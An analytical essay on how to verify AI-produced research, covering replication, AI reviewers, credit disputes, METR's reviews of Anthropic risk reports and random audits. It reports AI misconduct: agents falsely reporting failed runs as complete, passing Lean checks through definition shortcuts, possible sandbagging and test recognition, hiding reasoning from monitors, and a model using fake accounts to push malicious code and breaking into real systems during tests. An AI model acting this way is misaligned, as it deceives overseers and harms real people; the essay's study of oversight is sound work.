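The researchers were not experts in cryptography, so specialists might have checked the AES attack sooner. But the attacks differ mostly in the form of their results. Counterexamples, like attacks that can be run, can be quick to check. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) cites the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Claude's counterexample was hard to find but quick to check.

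### Repeating an experiment

Repeating the work is empirical research's closest equivalent to checking a proof with a kernel. A reviewer can rerun the author's code on the author's data, write new code from the paper's description, or collect new data.

Even human research often fails these tests, as figures collected by Gusev and Bernal Neira show. For a 2018 study, researchers requested the data and code for 204 *Science* papers and reproduced the findings of 26%. A researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone succeeded with 63.5%. Large projects that repeated experiments reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

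A failed replication is also harder to interpret than a false step in a proof. If an effect is real and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it, one replication in five will fail even though the original paper was right, and two in a row will fail 4% of the time. The original author can object that the second team used different subjects or materials, and experts may have no agreed way to decide whether the difference matters.

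A successful rerun can also mislead, because running the same code again repeats any mistake in it. Nor can a rerun show whether the experiment measures what the paper claims. Checking that is the counterpart of the statement check, and it requires someone who knows the field.

AI agents can now do much of the rerunning. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, the top score in 2024 was 21%, but a model from late 2025 reached 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. Another agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Experts can use these concerns to decide where to look, but some may be false alarms, so the two-fifths figure is not an error rate.

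Laboratory work takes longer, no matter who reviews it. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents proposed eight research programs in catalysis, but nobody has done the experiments, so reviewers can judge only the plans for now.

### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

ScientistTwo, a system from Google, takes problems from published machine-learning papers and tries to improve on the published methods. Google reports that it succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, with an average cost of about $3,800 on a subset of 33. Nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers on a par with accepted papers written by people.

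Another agent did much worse, although it used the same Claude Opus 4.8 model that ScientistTwo uses for its experiments. It started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers, and experts rejected both of its papers. This may be partly because each of ScientistTwo's problems came with a program that scores the result. The program lets the system discard its own failures and gives readers a standard they can agree on. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and Google evaluated ScientistTwo, its own system.

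Newer models are much better at scientific research tasks. On Terminal-Bench Science, which has 70 tasks from real research workflows, Opus 4.8 scores 10% and the later GPT-6 Astra scores 65%. But readers still need to check what agents report about their own work. In a study of 97 scientific workflows, three quarters of the failed runs in one setup ended with a message that the work was complete.

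Human peer review sets a fairly low standard for AI reviewers to meet. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers caught only 25% to 33% of the mistakes or weak points that researchers had planted in manuscripts. If three reviewers each find 30% of the errors independently, together they still miss 34% (0.7³).

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. If each judge had a 50% chance of missing an error, nine independent judges would all miss it 0.2% of the time, while two would both miss it 25% of the time. Other studies found that models favored their own output and that authors could manipulate them with text hidden in a submission, a particular risk for a conference that relies on AI reviews. Human readers also found fabricated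 or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review.

Most of these studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so today's models may review much better. The overlap between different models' errors may disappear more slowly, because companies train their models on similar data.

### Novelty and credit

A result can be correct even if the account of who discovered it is wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen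 team had shared with Claude.

Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

Another laboratory could confirm that the enzymes exist, but this would not settle the dispute. Reviewers would need dated records from Copenhagen, the agents' logs, and every instruction people gave the agents.

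Credit for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing about progress that he and Levent Alpöge had made. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool. The Lean proof does not help decide between these accounts.

Automated novelty checks can help with published work. In a 2026 benchmark, 18 models compared papers with possible earlier sources. Their verdicts on novelty were often right, but they much less often gave evidence that supported those verdicts. A tool for screening mathematical results found nothing when the earlier source was missing from the collections it searched, and unpublished work like Copenhagen's is always missing from them.

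### Is alignment research easier to check than to produce?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI systems carry out this research, reviewers may be checking work by the same kind of system whose trustworthiness is in doubt. An error may also stay hidden until someone relies on the result and it causes harm.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification is much easier than generation in nearly every field of research and development. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

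Both are right about some problems. Solutions to satisfiability problems can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Someone checking an arbitrary program or argument, however, has to consider ways it could fail that its author never mentioned. Claude's cryptographic attacks include both kinds of problem. The HAWK attack was easier to check than to find, while people spent longer checking the AES attack than Claude had spent finding it. The disagreement is therefore about which kind alignment research resembles.

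The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that empirical alignment research is easier to check than conceptual alignment research. An empirical study might test whether a training method makes a model more honest, and reviewers can judge it by the usual standards of experimental science. Conceptual research might ask whether that test would still be valid for a model far more capable than the people testing it. No available experiment can settle such a question, and experts disagree about how to approach it. Carlsmith suggests automating empirical research first and using the results to make it safer to automate conceptual research.

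Even the empirical part can produce results that experts interpret in opposite ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

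Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, or the models could have recognized the test. Only better training would be a reason to expect good behavior outside the test. Repeating the test would not show which explanation is right, because the models might recognize that test too.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

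The best record of experts reviewing a safety claim comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claimed that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals people did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

The argument looks a little like the outline of a proof, with numbered claims that support an overall conclusion. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. But logic alone cannot combine claims like these, because the result depends on how they are related. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same flaw defeats both.

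METR published its assessment of this argument on October 20 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but didn't alter any conclusion.

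The three reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They accepted the conclusion for now but rejected much of the support for it, as a referee might with a plausible theorem whose proof has gaps.

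Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could have judged the monitoring too favorably, with no way to discover their mistake.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an earlier example of how the exchange between author and reviewer can work. Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR asked, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employees had acted as whistleblowers. It classified an issue as "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it was likely to change the main conclusion. This is close to the distinction between a gap and a fatal error in a proof.

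METR found no critical issues in that report. The number of significant issues fell from six in an earlier version of METR's review to three in the final one, partly because Anthropic revised its report. One of METR's remaining objections was that a model might reason its way to a harmful action without writing the reasoning down for monitors to see. METR thought this unlikely for the models in question.

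In November 2026 METR had much more access, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were redacted.

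METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR also thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Unlike Deolalikar's readers, outside experts who disagree with either judgment cannot examine the evidence themselves.

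Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot serve as a real check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. METR's harsh criticism of the August report is some evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes, but the objections about staff and authority remain.

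### Findings too dangerous to publish

In some cases even the claim is partly secret. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings did not affect the US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

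Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) adds that they also did not explain whether the weaknesses break those standards or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. People online speculated about the missing details, and some feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Experts could refute the false alarm about the Riemann proof by pointing to the actual result, but they could not do so with these rumors.

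An attack need not stay secret for long when nobody uses the system it targets. Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and published it in July. If people rely on a scheme every day, publishing an attack early could help attackers before anyone has had time to replace the scheme.

A company can still prove a few things without revealing its method. It could post an encrypted description now and release the decryption key later to show when it made the discovery, much as First Proof's organizers did with their answers. If the attack is fast enough to run, outsiders could supply a test key and ask the company to break it. But this test would reveal which system is weak, and it would not work for an attack as slow as the one on AES.

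### Authors who hide errors

A dishonest author can put a false claim where reviewers are least likely to look, while an honest author doesn't choose where mistakes occur. If reviewers check 90% of a paper perfectly and skip the rest, they will miss 10% of randomly placed errors but every error the author deliberately put in the part they skip.

AI systems can produce a similar pattern without clearly intending to deceive. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case where 34 of a group of agents' 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. If training or repeated attempts select for whatever passes a check, errors will tend to collect where that check is weak.

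In alignment research, reviewers also have to consider that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. Anthropic argued in 2025 that this would rarely help a model with harmful goals, because people would give fewer opportunities to a model that seemed less capable. METR disagreed, arguing that such a model might benefit from misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

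### Assessors, audits and checkable output

When companies will not publish evidence, one response is to embed outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-member METR team access similar to that of employees. The team publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto the team's reports, as it could in October. The month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, under which it can redact confidential information and request delays.

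Preparing evidence for outsiders can itself expose mistakes. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident.

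Random audits make it harder for an author to predict where reviewers will look. If a paper reports 20 experiments, one of them with a false result, a reviewer who reruns two at random has a 10% chance of rerunning that one. An author who includes one false result in each of 30 such papers has a 4% chance of escaping every time (0.9³⁰). Reviewers can also use audits to estimate how common errors are. If auditors who would recognize any fatal error find none in 100 randomly chosen papers, the true rate of fatal errors is probably below 3%.

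Random samples are much less useful for finding rare disasters. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic instead used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. This search covers far more material than an audit, but Claude may overlook the same kinds of behavior that another Claude model fails to recognize as wrong.

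People can also ask AI systems for results in a form that is easier to check, such as an attack that runs instead of an argument that it would work. An experimental paper can include its data, code and complete logs, including failed runs. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, automated reviewers with access to such logs detected nearly all the failures that researchers had planted, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code.

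Something similar is possible for part of alignment research. Researchers can train a hidden flaw into a model, then test whether an AI-designed method finds it without any information about what it is. Everyone can agree on the method's score because the researchers know the right answer. But flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so to trust the method on a real model, reviewers would still have to judge an argument that the planted flaws resemble the ones that matter.
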